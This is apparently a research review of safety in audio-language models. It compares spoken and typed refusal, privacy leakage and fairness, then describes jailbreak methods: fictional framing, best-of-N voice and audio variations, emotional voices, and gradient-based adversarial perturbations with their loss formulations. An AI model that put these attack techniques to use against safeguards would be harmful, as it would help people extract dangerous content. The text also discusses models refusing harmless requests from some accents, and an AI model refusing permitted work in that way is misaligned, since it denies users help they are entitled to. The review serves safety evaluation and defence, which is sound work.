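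Jailbreaks lowered refusal in both text and speech, usually more in text. Gemini-3-Flash refused 17.4 per cent of single-message English jailbreaks when they were typed and 47.7 per cent when they were spoken, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0 per cent when typed and 63.3 per cent when spoken. Attacks spread over several messages left most models refusing fewer than 15 per cent of typed requests, and Gemini-3-Pro refused no more often in speech. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that, on average across 12 audio-language models, jailbreaks designed for text models succeeded more often in text than when read aloud.

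These jailbreak results don't show that models are more careful with spoken requests. Wang and colleagues noticed that models tended to write long, detailed harmful answers to typed jailbreaks but often gave short refusals in speech, which they attribute to a stronger tendency to be helpful in text. Many jailbreaks are also long and oddly worded, so the spoken versions may fail because the model doesn't understand them.

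### Why another study found a loss of safety

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found that two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, were less safe in speech than in text. They gave each model 1,400 unsafe requests from 14 categories, read by a single synthetic voice. Safety was about 31 per cent worse in speech for Qwen2-Audio and 22 per cent worse for Phi-4. These are relative changes, so a 31 per cent drop would lower a safety score of 60 per cent to about 41 per cent.

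The age of the models may be part of the explanation. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, and Alibaba has since replaced it with Qwen3-Omni, which refused about 98 per cent of harmful English requests in VoxSafeBench, whether written or spoken. Alibaba may have done more safety training on speech, but the two studies used different requests, so comparing their results can't establish this.

Aloufi and colleagues also excluded requests that the model had misunderstood. Such requests can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 70 per cent of the harmful requests it understands and answers the rest. If it understands every typed request, 30 per cent of its replies are harmful. If it understands only 80 per cent of spoken requests and gives harmless, irrelevant replies to the others, the figure falls to 24 per cent (0.8 × 30), even though the model still refuses the same share of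 the requests it understands.

Wang and colleagues checked comprehension differently, by transcribing every synthetic clip with Whisper and discarding those with more than 5 per cent of the words wrong. This ensured that the speech was clear, but not that the model under test understood it. If a model misunderstood a request and gave an off-topic reply without harmful content, the scoring could count that reply as safe. This probably had little effect on the results for harmful requests in the table, since misunderstanding is unlikely to produce refusal rates of 92 to 98 per cent. It could matter more for spoken jailbreaks.

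Refusal rates also depend on how a study defines a refusal. Aloufi and colleagues report rates of only about 46 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 50 per cent for Phi-4 in speech. These look far worse than the results in the table, but they exclude harmless answers that weren't refusals, which made up roughly another 40 per cent. Counting both, about 88 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's answers and 90 per cent of Phi-4's were safe. Wang and colleagues would have counted at least some of the harmless answers as refusals, because they include replies that redirect the user to safe help. Only 10 to 11 per cent of the two models' answers were harmful, which is not far from Feng and colleagues' baseline of 7.1 per cent.

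Lin and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. By this measure, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0 per cent of harmful spoken requests. It also refused 21.6 per cent of harmless requests with similar wording, but only 1.23 per cent of the tasks in a general audio test. How often the model refuses harmless requests therefore depends heavily on how closely they resemble harmful ones, and a test with only everyday requests would not have revealed this problem.

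Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, which adds some uncertainty. When Aloufi and colleagues asked people to check a sample of their judge's decisions, the people agreed with the judge 85.33 per cent of the time. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) had audio-language models rate the safety of spoken conversations from the sound, the transcript or both. Adding sound to the transcript helped some judges and hindered others. A study's result may therefore depend on whether its judge receives sound, text or both, as well as on how the tested model behaves.

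Synthetic voices are another possible source of error, since nearly all of this speech was synthesised. Ivry and Watanabe re-synthesised one turn at a time in 100 safe conversations, and the judges' scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the original conversations were already synthetic, so this test doesn't show how human and synthetic speech differ. Wang and colleagues made the more useful comparison by having three people record the same scripts for some of their tests. Average scores on the safety and privacy tests moved by no more than 3.2 points. However, the recordings did not include the plainly harmful requests, so the evidence that refusal carries over comes from synthetic speech.

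### Secrets and fairness

The two Gemini models' protection of secrets did not carry over to speech. Gemini-3-Pro leaked 19.4 per cent of English credentials when the user typed them and 81.1 per cent when the user spoke them. Wang and colleagues describe this as text safeguards failing to transfer to speech, but the open models all leaked slightly less in clean speech than in text, by three to seven percentage points with English and Chinese combined. Most of them leaked about two thirds or more of the typed credentials, so they had little protection to lose. Gemini-3-Pro was the only model with strong protection in text, so it is the best test of transfer in this group.

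Gemini-3-Pro also leaked more in speech than in text when the sensitive information had no fixed format, such as a person's health or a confidential matter at work. Its leakage rose from 8.0 per cent in text to 37.3 per cent in clean speech, with the languages combined. With varied speech, it leaked 22.3 per cent of this information in English and 68.0 per cent in Chinese. When asked, it recognised most of the Chinese information as sensitive, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers do less safety training in Chinese. They present this only as a hypothesis because the companies don't publish what is in their training data.

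The credential tests are strict, because the model is told to repeat, format, check or save a secret and any restatement counts as a leak. People who dictate their own account number and ask the assistant to read it back might not see the answer as a failure. But the same standard applied to text and speech, so the rise in Gemini-3-Pro's leakage still needs an explanation. Gemini-3-Flash shows especially clearly that a model can recognise a credential as sensitive and still leak it. In clean English speech, it identified 98.0 per cent of the credentials as sensitive when asked, but leaked 88.8 per cent of them when given a task.

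The Gemini models were also less fair in speech than in text. Wang and colleagues described two people who differed only in a trait such as gender or immigration status and asked the model to choose between them. The fair response was to stay neutral. The Gemini models did this less often in speech, by 4 to 25 points depending on the topic and language. The open models gave erratic results, and some stayed neutral more often in speech.

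### When only the voice or the scene signals a risk

Wang and colleagues built Tier 2 to test whether a model takes account of anything beyond the words, which Tier 1 can't show. Every transcript in Tier 2 is harmless. In one test, a speaker asks how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill. The model should answer an adult directly, but if the speaker is a child, it should notice and suggest getting help from an adult. Other tests use slurred speech from someone who wants driving directions, an angry voice asking about a sharp knife, or other people audible while the user raises a private matter.

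A language model and then a person checked each transcript to make sure the words alone gave no reason for caution. The tested models received a general reminder to consider who was speaking, how they sounded and what was happening around them, without specifying which cue was present or how to respond. This reminder makes the test easier than ordinary use, where nobody gives the model such a hint.

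A model got credit only if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user, declined to answer or redirected the user. GPT-4o-Audio got no credit in the child-voice test because it answered every question directly. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, responded appropriately 49.3 per cent of the time.

To find out why models fail, Wang and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, they kept the recording but asked directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In the other, they wrote the cue into the request, for example "The speaker is a child". Gemini-3-Pro's results, in per cent, were as follows.

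| Cue | Identified when asked | Acted on when heard | Acted on when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Angry voice | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Other people within earshot | 91.5 | 94.3 | 100.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually identify a child's voice, and it usually responded appropriately when the cue was in writing, but it acted on the voice less than half as often. Wang and colleagues call this failure the speech grounding gap. The gap was most extreme in Qwen3-Omni without its reasoning mode, which identified a child's voice in 90.0 per cent of recordings but acted on it in 0.5 per cent.

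If *A* is a model's score when it hears the cue, *T* its score when it reads the cue, and *R* the best score among three strong text models that read it, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$R - A = (T - A) + (R - T) .$$

The first part is the loss from having to hear the cue, and the second is the loss that remains even when the model is told the cue. For Gemini-3-Pro and the child's voice, *R* is 92.5, so the two parts are 45.5 and 7.5 points. For the angry voice they are 15.7 and 56.8. Most of the angry-voice loss has little to do with audio, because the model often doesn't try to calm an angry user even when told about the anger. The weaker open models have a more basic problem, which is recognising the cue. Kimi-Audio identified a child's voice only 1.3 per cent of the time, so it could rarely act on that cue.

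The question about the cue is an imperfect test of hearing. If every recording in the child-voice test contained a child, as the scoring implies, a model that tended to answer "child" would do well without listening carefully. Human listeners recognised the synthetic children in 98.5 per cent of the clips they reviewed, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the child-voice test with recordings of real children. They did use such recordings to repeat the test with a child in the background, and the average score rose only from 19.2 to 21.6 per cent. So the gap probably isn't an artefact of synthetic speech, though its size may differ for real children.

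The gap is not universal. Gemini-3-Pro nearly always took account of other people within earshot, usually by warning the user and then answering. It was less reliable at keeping one speaker's secret from another, and revealed the secret about 36 per cent of the time when someone with a different voice asked for it in English. Fairness also fell sharply when the model had to tell two people apart by sound. On questions about criminality in English, it stayed neutral 90.1 per cent of the time when the recording described the two people in words, but 27.9 per cent when only their voices or surroundings differed.

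Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training treats speech only as a source of words, ignoring what it reveals about who is speaking and where. They cite earlier analyses in which a model's early layers encoded vocal cues and its content-focused middle layers progressively suppressed them. If that is the cause, more written safety training won't close the gap, and developers would need training examples in which the right answer depends on the voice.

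### What developers report

OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card reported in 2024 that refusals trained in text had carried over well to audio. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the later Tier 1 results agree. The card also described anecdotal signs that safety weakened with poor recording quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking, but it gave no rates for these effects. Wang and colleagues found that noise and varied voices barely affected the refusal of harmful requests, although their background sounds were fairly mild and they did not test interruptions.

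Some refusals have no counterpart in text, and developers have to train them separately. According to the same card, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess things about a speaker that can't be determined from their voice. Wang and colleagues asked models to infer five sensitive attributes from voice recordings. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7 per cent of these questions, while Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26 per cent. The difference is consistent with voice-specific training working, but the coverage was uneven, since GPT-4o-Audio refused 98.0 per cent of the questions about income and only 10.6 per cent of those about health.

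When GPT-Live, OpenAI's 2026 successor, refuses a request, the user can't tell whether the refusal comes from the voice model's training or from the separate checks that OpenAI runs during a call. An attacker's request may get past the model and still fail at a check. VoxSafeBench tested neither GPT-Live nor Google's Gemini 4 Live, so its results may not hold for the voice products that most people now use.

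## Attacks that change the words, the voice or the recording

A user can try to get a forbidden answer by rewording the request, saying it in a different voice or editing the recording. None of these methods requires gradients or the model's weights, so people can also try them on commercial products.

Researchers have tested such methods on different models, with different requests and judges, so most of their success rates are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues instead tested five attacks, and plain speech as a baseline, on the same ten open models with the same 100 harmful requests. A speech synthesiser read everything aloud, and the models received only the audio. For the attacks on wording, a language model rewrote each request once. For the attacks on the voice and the recording, the researchers made 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer.

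| What the attacker changes | Attack success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain speech) | 0.071 | 3.3 |
| Words: a typical text jailbreak, read aloud | 0.176 | 10.7 |
| Words: harmless material around the request | 0.165 | 11.2 |
| Words: a fictional role for the model | 0.376 | 11.9 |
| Recording: best of 20 processed versions | 0.223 | 58.5 |
| Voice and language: best of 20 versions | 0.458 | 74.8 |

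The ten models range from 3 to 30 billion parameters, and none is a closed commercial product. The speech is all synthetic, and the requests come from a benchmark written for text models. The rates therefore show that these weaknesses exist in open models, but they don't predict how often an attack would work on ChatGPT or Gemini. The scoring looks sound, because the language model used as the judge agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.858, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

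### Changing the words

Fiction may weaken refusal because it makes a model's training to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests. The model has learned to refuse mostly from examples that state the harmful request openly, and a request inside a story looks less like those examples. Dilution, which surrounds the request with harmless tasks or talk, may work because the harmful sentence becomes a small part of the input.

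Reading a typical text jailbreak aloud worked mainly on two of the ten models, both from Mistral's Voxtral family, which gave harmful answers to 46 and 74 of the 100 requests. These two account for most of the 0.176 average. The other eight averaged 7 harmful answers, compared with about 6 for plain speech. Fictional framing had a broader effect. It raised Qwen3-Omni's harmful answers from 0 in plain speech to 45. But all three kinds of rewording reduced Audio Flamingo 3's harmful answers, from 22 to 7 or fewer, perhaps because it had trouble following longer requests.

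An earlier experiment gives some support to that guess. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, converted five established text jailbreaks to synthetic speech and tested them on one cascade and three end-to-end models. On the end-to-end models, the attacks succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42.7 per cent in text. Four of the five did worse than the harmful request spoken without a jailbreak.

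Chen, Song and colleagues trace these failures to two practical obstacles. Text jailbreaks are often long, and an encoder like Whisper's accepts at most 30 seconds of sound, while models that use discrete audio tokens need many more tokens for speech than for the same words as text. The problem with the fifth jailbreak was different, because it relies on strings of symbols and invented words, which a synthesiser may be unable to pronounce and a recogniser unable to transcribe. The four jailbreaks made of ordinary sentences still worked on the cascade, as one would expect, since it turns speech back into text.

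Neither obstacle is a safeguard, and a shorter jailbreak or a more capable model can remove the first. Feng and colleagues' reworded requests averaged 23 to 26 seconds, so most would fit into Whisper's window. *DeepInception*, a jailbreak built from stories within stories, was among the five that failed to carry over to the end-to-end models Chen, Song and colleagues tested. But in *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded on more than 80 per cent of requests when a neutral synthetic voice read it to Gemini 2.0 Flash. As models get better at following long recordings, spoken versions of text jailbreaks will probably work better against them, unless safety training improves as well.

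An attack can fail without the model refusing. Yu and colleagues examined the failed attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni, a fairly small open model, and found that only 13.1 per cent ended in refusals. In the rest, the model stopped in the middle of its answer, kept repeating the same sentences, or did both.

*Now You Hear Me* is best known for a success rate of 98.26 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The paper's abstract attributes this result to the narrative format delivered in synthetic speech, but the attack also used a language model to revise each request over 30 rounds, carrying the most effective speaking style from one round to the next. With an ordinary voice, the same process reached 89.61 per cent. Without the revisions, the fictional framing reached 86.15 per cent when typed and 88.65 per cent in the best of five speaking styles. Gemini 2.0 Flash was therefore already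 very vulnerable to fictional framing in text, and speech added only a few points.

### What repeated tries can do

The two 20-version attacks in the table are forms of best-of-N sampling, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They had people record 159 harmful requests, then tried up to 7,200 versions of each, randomly changing the speed, pitch, volume and background sound. The attack succeeded on 59 per cent of the requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71 per cent with the GPT-4o service behind ChatGPT's Advanced voice mode, and 87 per cent with DiVA, an open model. They reviewed every flagged answer by hand, but counted even an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

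If every try had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds would be

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With *p* = 0.071, the success rate for plain speech, and *N* = 20, the formula gives about 0.77, well above the 0.458 that Feng and colleagues observed for the voice variations. The 0.77 is this report's calculation, not a figure from their paper. The comparison is rough because 19 of the 20 versions used other voices or languages, each with its own success rate.

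The most likely reason for the shortfall is that successes cluster on certain requests and certain models. Suppose that each of the *n* combinations of a model and a request has its own chance *p*<sub>i</sub>. The expected success rate after *N* tries is then

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N ,$$

which is always lower than the first formula gives for the average *p*, unless all the *p*<sub>i</sub> are equal or *N* is 1. For example, if half the combinations had a chance of 0.142 and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.071, but 20 tries would break only about 0.48 of them.

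Applying the first formula to each of the ten models separately and averaging the results gives about 0.51, so differences between models could explain most of the gap. The close match is partly luck, though. For Audio Flamingo 3, the formula predicts 0.99 but the observed rate was 0.55, which suggests that many requests failed in all 20 versions. For Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat, it predicts zero because neither gave a harmful answer to requests in plain speech, yet changing the voice or the language produced harmful answers to 0.24 and 0.44 of the requests.

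Variation was also essential in this experiment because the models always chose the most probable next token, so playing them the same recording 20 times should have produced the same answer each time. Commercial models usually choose with some randomness, so repeating a recording can also succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that, after 500 tries, altered recordings had drawn harmful answers to 3 times as many requests on GPT-4o as repeated plays of the unaltered ones, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they resubmitted a successful input, it drew a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time.

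Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate *S* grows with the number of tries roughly according to a power law,

$$-\ln S = a\,N^{-b} ,$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. To take an illustrative value, if *b* is 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of *S*. A success rate of 25 per cent would rise to 50 per cent and, after another tenfold increase, to 71 per cent. Independent tries with one common *p* would use up the remaining requests much faster, so the slow climb also suggests that some requests are far harder to break than others. Developers can make use of this regularity. For audio, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

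### Changing the voice

If an end-to-end model's safety training covered few kinds of voice, an unfamiliar voice may shift the model's activations away from those that lead to refusal. Switching to another language can have a similar effect, since developers may have given the model fewer examples of refusal in that language.

The attack that reached 0.458 changed both the voice and the language. Its 20 versions of each request varied in accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, and used machine translation to vary the language. About 86 per cent of the 2,000 recordings were in a language other than English. Translation may therefore account for much of the result, which doesn't isolate the effect of changing the voice. For three of the ten models, including Qwen3-Omni, a single rewording of the request as fiction worked better than all 20 versions together. But a guard model that screened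 the audio for harmful speech barely reduced the success of the variations.

VoxSafeBench, by contrast, found that varied accents, ages and emotions hardly changed how often models refused plainly harmful requests. Both findings can be true, because a model can refuse a request in one voice and answer it in another without its average refusal rate changing. VoxSafeBench averaged the responses to single recordings, whereas a best-of-20 attack succeeds if the model complies in any one of 20 responses.

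Experiments that keep the words fixed show more clearly what the voice contributes. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesised speech for 520 harmful requests, using a neutral tone and five emotions at three intensities each, while keeping the speaker the same. A recording entered the set of 8,320 only if at least three listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity.

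The speaker's emotion made little difference on the safer models. The share of unsafe answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash ranged from 2.8 per cent for an angry voice to 4.8 per cent for a disgusted one, and Qwen2.5-Omni never exceeded 0.4 per cent. The share varied more for models with weak safety training, ranging from 70.8 to 81.0 per cent for the larger version of SALMONN. The most dangerous emotion differed between models, and for the smaller SALMONN a neutral voice drew the most unsafe answers.

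Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion often carries the greatest risk, but their evidence is thin. They compared intensities only for each model's worst emotion. Unsafe answers peaked at medium intensity for five of the ten models, at low for two and at high for two, and the last model showed no difference. Some of the peaks are very small. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium and high intensity differ by 6 requests out of 520. The clearest effect of intensity does not fit their conclusion. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the unsafe share rose from 3.5 per cent with mild anger to 16.9 per cent with strong anger.

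In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues report larger effects in four open models. With the wording unchanged, an emotional voice raised the success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones. They therefore suggest that models are less cautious with lower-pitched voices. They then built an attack that also rewrites the request in emotional language and trains a small network to pick a voice for each request. The table shows what each part contributed, measured as the percentage of requests that succeeded within three tries.

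| Version of the attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, plain voice | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional words, plain voice | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Emotional words, random voices | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Emotional words, chosen voices | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

Random voices added only 2 to 3 points on the two Qwen models, and choosing the voice to suit the request added about 13 more. On MERaLiON and Ultravox, random voices added 14.6 and 9.4 points, and choosing the voice added only 2 to 3 more. Li and colleagues had already noticed that the most effective voice varied by request, which helps explain why trying several voices succeeds on more requests than trying the single best one. The choices learned on Qwen2-Audio also worked on GPT-4o, with smaller gains of 2.1 to 9.5 points.

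*StyleBreak* and the emotion study used the same speech synthesiser and drew on the same collection of requests, but they report different failure rates for Qwen2-Audio even without an attack. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.5 per cent of neutral requests in the emotion study and failed on 10.0 per cent in *StyleBreak*. The three tries may explain part of the difference, and the scoring probably explains more. *StyleBreak* used a classifier that checks whether the model answered directly, while the judge in the emotion study also required harmful content. By *StyleBreak*'s stricter measure, which counts violations of a safety policy, the full attack on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time rather than 22.2 per cent.

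Persuasive delivery seems to help most when the wording has already weakened the model's safeguards. On GPT-4o, the fiction-based jailbreak that Yu and colleagues tested succeeded on 44.4 per cent of requests when typed, 48.1 per cent in a neutral voice and 57.9 per cent in the best of five persuasive styles. Choosing the best style after seeing the results somewhat overstates the effect. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper gives two rates for the neutral voice, 56.15 and 80.3 per cent, so the best style added either 28 points or 4. Without the fictional framing, an urgent voice raised success only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent on GPT-4o and from 4.3 to 5.6 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A check with human speakers found an effect in the same direction, but it used only 20 requests, and an authoritative tone produced two more successes on each model.

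### Processing the recording

Changes of speed or pitch, echo, background noise and compression all leave the words recognisable. Developers want speech encoders to cope with such changes because phones and rooms produce them all the time. If the safety training used only clean recordings, the model may understand a distorted request but be slightly less likely to refuse it. These changes exploit the model less precisely than adversarial perturbations computed with gradients, but anyone with an audio editor can make them.

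Feng and colleagues found that using 20 processed versions raised the average rate of harmful answers from 0.071 to 0.223. They used Whisper to check that the words survived, so the increase is unlikely to come from garbled requests. Most of it occurred in models that already gave some harmful answers to plain speech. The number of requests that got harmful answers rose from 22 to 62 for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 7 to 34 for MOSS-Audio-8B, but only from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-Omni. Ordinary processing thus seems to worsen existing weaknesses in a model's safety training more than it creates new ones. The versions mixed several kinds of processing, so the rates don't isolate the effect of compression or any other single change.

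Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, tested closed models and found them most vulnerable on specialised topics. For general harmful requests, most audio effects succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, plain synthetic speech succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-Audio, and adding a single common effect raised this to 74.0 per cent. The models were also vulnerable on different topics. On requests about child sexual exploitation, attacks succeeded up to 63.3 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but less than 25 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-Audio.

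Hughes and colleagues found models generally robust to any single change, so it is surprising that one simple effect nearly tripled a success rate. The difference may come from the topics or from the scoring, since the judge decided whether an answer was inappropriate, which is a looser test than whether it gave usable help. Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, so an independent replication would be especially useful. They infer that the models' safeguards respond to acoustic patterns rather than meaning. But the same effects made little difference to general harmful requests, which better fits their other suggestion, that safety training covers some topics more thoroughly than others.

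### What the attacks cost in time

Fictional framing took 11.9 seconds per request, about 3.6 times as long as plain speech, and the voice variations took 74.8 seconds, or 22 times as long. Dividing these times by the success rates gives about 32 seconds per harmful answer for fiction, 163 for the variations and 47 for plain requests. Fiction was the only attack faster than plain requests by this measure. But plain requests work on only 7 per cent of cases, so an attacker using them soon stops getting new harmful answers. The variations suit an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request and is willing to wait for it.

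These times depend on the equipment. Feng and colleagues synthesised the plain requests in larger batches than the others, which makes the attacks look slower, and a person who talks to the assistant doesn't need a synthesiser. Even 75 seconds would hardly deter an attacker, but the searches of Hughes and colleagues take much longer. The voice variations needed about 1.6 seconds per try for the model's reply and the judging. At that rate, 7,200 tries would take roughly three hours for each request that used them all. A company could also notice thousands of near-identical requests from one account.

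### Speakers who aren't attacking anyone

An accent that an attacker imitates may be another user's ordinary accent. Feng and colleagues' survey describes a study by Roh and colleagues in which synthetic non-native accents jailbroke models more often than native ones. It also describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which certain accents made the SALMONN models notably less safe. If these results hold for real speakers, models protect some users less than others. For example, a model might refuse and offer help when a person in distress asks about ways to harm themselves in one accent, but answer the same question in another.

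An accent could also cause the opposite error. If it shifted the model's activations towards refusal, the model would turn down harmless requests, and the speaker would have no way of knowing why. None of these experiments measured this effect. Feng and colleagues did report a benign refusal rate, but all their harmless requests were in English, in the voice of a middle-aged man with a neutral accent. Even a test with many voices could hide the problem if researchers published only the average. A system that refused 10 per cent of harmless requests from four fifths of its users and 30 per cent from the rest would have an overall refusal rate of 14 per cent.

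If developers respond to these attacks by treating unusual voices as suspicious, they will make matters worse for people who have those voices. They would do better to train and test refusal on the same requests spoken in many real accents, and to publish refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests for each accent. The evidence so far comes almost entirely from synthetic accents, which may exaggerate or miss features of real speech.

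## Computed perturbations: noise that changes what the model hears

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to calculate a change to the audio, rather than guessing at one by speeding up the recording or adding street noise. The attacker adjusts the whole waveform slightly and repeats until the model produces the chosen output. Researchers did this to speech recognisers years before audio-language models became common, and most of the newer attacks are variations on the same calculation.

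### From wrong transcripts to inaudible changes

Early attacks on neural speech recognisers mostly caused spelling mistakes, which are of little use to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how to make a recogniser write any sentence the attacker chose. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, using its weights. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random and made the recogniser output every one exactly.

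DeepSpeech cuts sound into 50 slices per second and assigns a probability to each letter in each slice. It then merges repeated letters and drops blanks, so many different letter sequences produce the same sentence. The attack raises the combined probability of all the sequences that produce the attacker's chosen sentence. Longer sentences needed slightly louder changes to the audio. Carlini and Wagner also got DeepSpeech to transcribe classical music as speech, and to transcribe nothing when someone was talking. A system that checks conversations by reading transcripts could therefore miss what was said.

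The largest change to a recording averaged about 3 per cent of the recording's peak amplitude. The attack required access to the model's weights. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), an attack on DeepSpeech without the weights succeeded only 35 per cent of the time, even though its targets were just two words long.

Carlini and Wagner described their changes as nearly inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could hear them. The earlier method limited the size of the largest change, which tends to spread faint noise evenly through the recording, including the quiet moments where listeners notice it most.

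The solution came from masking, a property of hearing in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 encoders rely on it to discard details listeners won't hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of hearing thresholds to place a perturbation. In its listening study, people transcribed the altered recordings and rated their quality much higher when the thresholds were used.

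Qin and colleagues calculated, for each short stretch of a recording, how loud a sound at each frequency *k* could be before a listener would hear it over the original. They called this threshold θ(*k*). If *p*(*k*) is the level of the added change at that frequency, in decibels, and there are *K* frequencies, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{\,p(k)-\theta(k),\,0\,\} .$$

The attack is not penalised for any change below the masking threshold, so the change can be fairly strong as long as louder speech covers it. The attack first finds a small change that fools the recogniser, then reshapes it to fit under the thresholds. It succeeded on every full sentence tested against Lingvo, a leading recogniser at the time, and a listening study reportedly confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

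### Aiming at an answer instead of a transcript

An attack on a recogniser has one correct result, the chosen sentence. A jailbreak can succeed with countless different answers, and a prompt injection with any output that triggers the behaviour the attacker wants. But the gradient calculation needs something definite to aim at, so the attacker usually picks a target text, made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>m</sub>, and solves

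$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid x+\delta,\,c,\,y_{<i}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here *x* is the original recording and δ is the change, with one number for every number in the waveform. The context *c* is the rest of the input, such as a typed instruction. *P* is the probability that the model writes the next token of the target, given the altered recording, the context and the target tokens before it. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is zero when the model is certain to write the target and rises as the target becomes less likely. No number in the waveform can change by more than ε. The attacker adjusts the recording and leaves the model's weights fixed, whereas a developer training the model would adjust the weights instead of the recordings.

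Long targets are hard to reach because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If the model gives each token of a 20-token target a probability of 0.9, it will write the whole target only about 12 per cent of the time when sampling. At 0.99 per token, this rises to 82 per cent. An attacker can therefore aim for just the opening words of a cooperative answer and hope the model continues in the same way.

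*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) found that tailoring the target opening to each model and request worked better than using one fixed opening for all of them. SpeechGPT, an early open model, often repeats a question before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. An opening that one model would naturally write may therefore be unlikely from the other, which makes it harder for the attack to elicit.

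Even a well-chosen target text only approximates what the attacker wants. The loss measures how likely the model is to produce that text, but the judge scores whatever the model writes. A model can produce the cooperative opening and then refuse or continue with something useless.

### Why audio tokens block the calculation

A model that uses discrete audio tokens replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose the encoder produced a single number and the list had two entries, 0 and 1. A sound encoded as 0.30 becomes 0. If the attacker nudges it to 0.31, it still becomes 0, so the language model receives the same input and its output doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker can't use it to choose which direction to move in. At 0.5, where the token switches to 1, the gradient doesn't exist.

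Chen and colleagues made gradients usable by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Kang and colleagues first search for a sequence of tokens that would make the target answer likely, ignoring sound. Then they adjust the waveform until each of the encoder's vectors is closer to the intended token than to any other. Gradients work in this second step because the distance to a token, unlike the choice of token, changes smoothly.

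Attackers can also work without gradients. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, swapped individual tokens, measured how likely each version made the target answer, and kept the best one. Attackers use much the same search on text.

### Measuring how loud the change is

Researchers often describe the size of a perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original sound with the power of the change. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the ratio has two equivalent forms:

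$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20\log_{10}\frac{A_x}{A_\delta} .$$

*P*<sub>x</sub> and *P*<sub>δ</sub> are the average powers of the sound and the change, and *A*<sub>x</sub> and *A*<sub>δ</sub> are their root-mean-square amplitudes, a kind of average size. At 0 decibels, the sound and the change are equally strong. At 20 decibels, the change has 10 per cent of the sound's amplitude and 1 per cent of its power. At 30 decibels, it has about 3 per cent of the sound's amplitude, and at 40 decibels, 1 per cent.

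Carlini and Wagner report an average of −31 decibels, but this figure compares the highest peak of the change with the highest peak of the recording, so it is not a signal-to-noise ratio. Speech has brief peaks and many quiet stretches, while a computed change may stay close to its maximum throughout. If the speech peaked at eight times its average amplitude and the change stayed at its peak, their figure would correspond to a signal-to-noise ratio of only 13 decibels.

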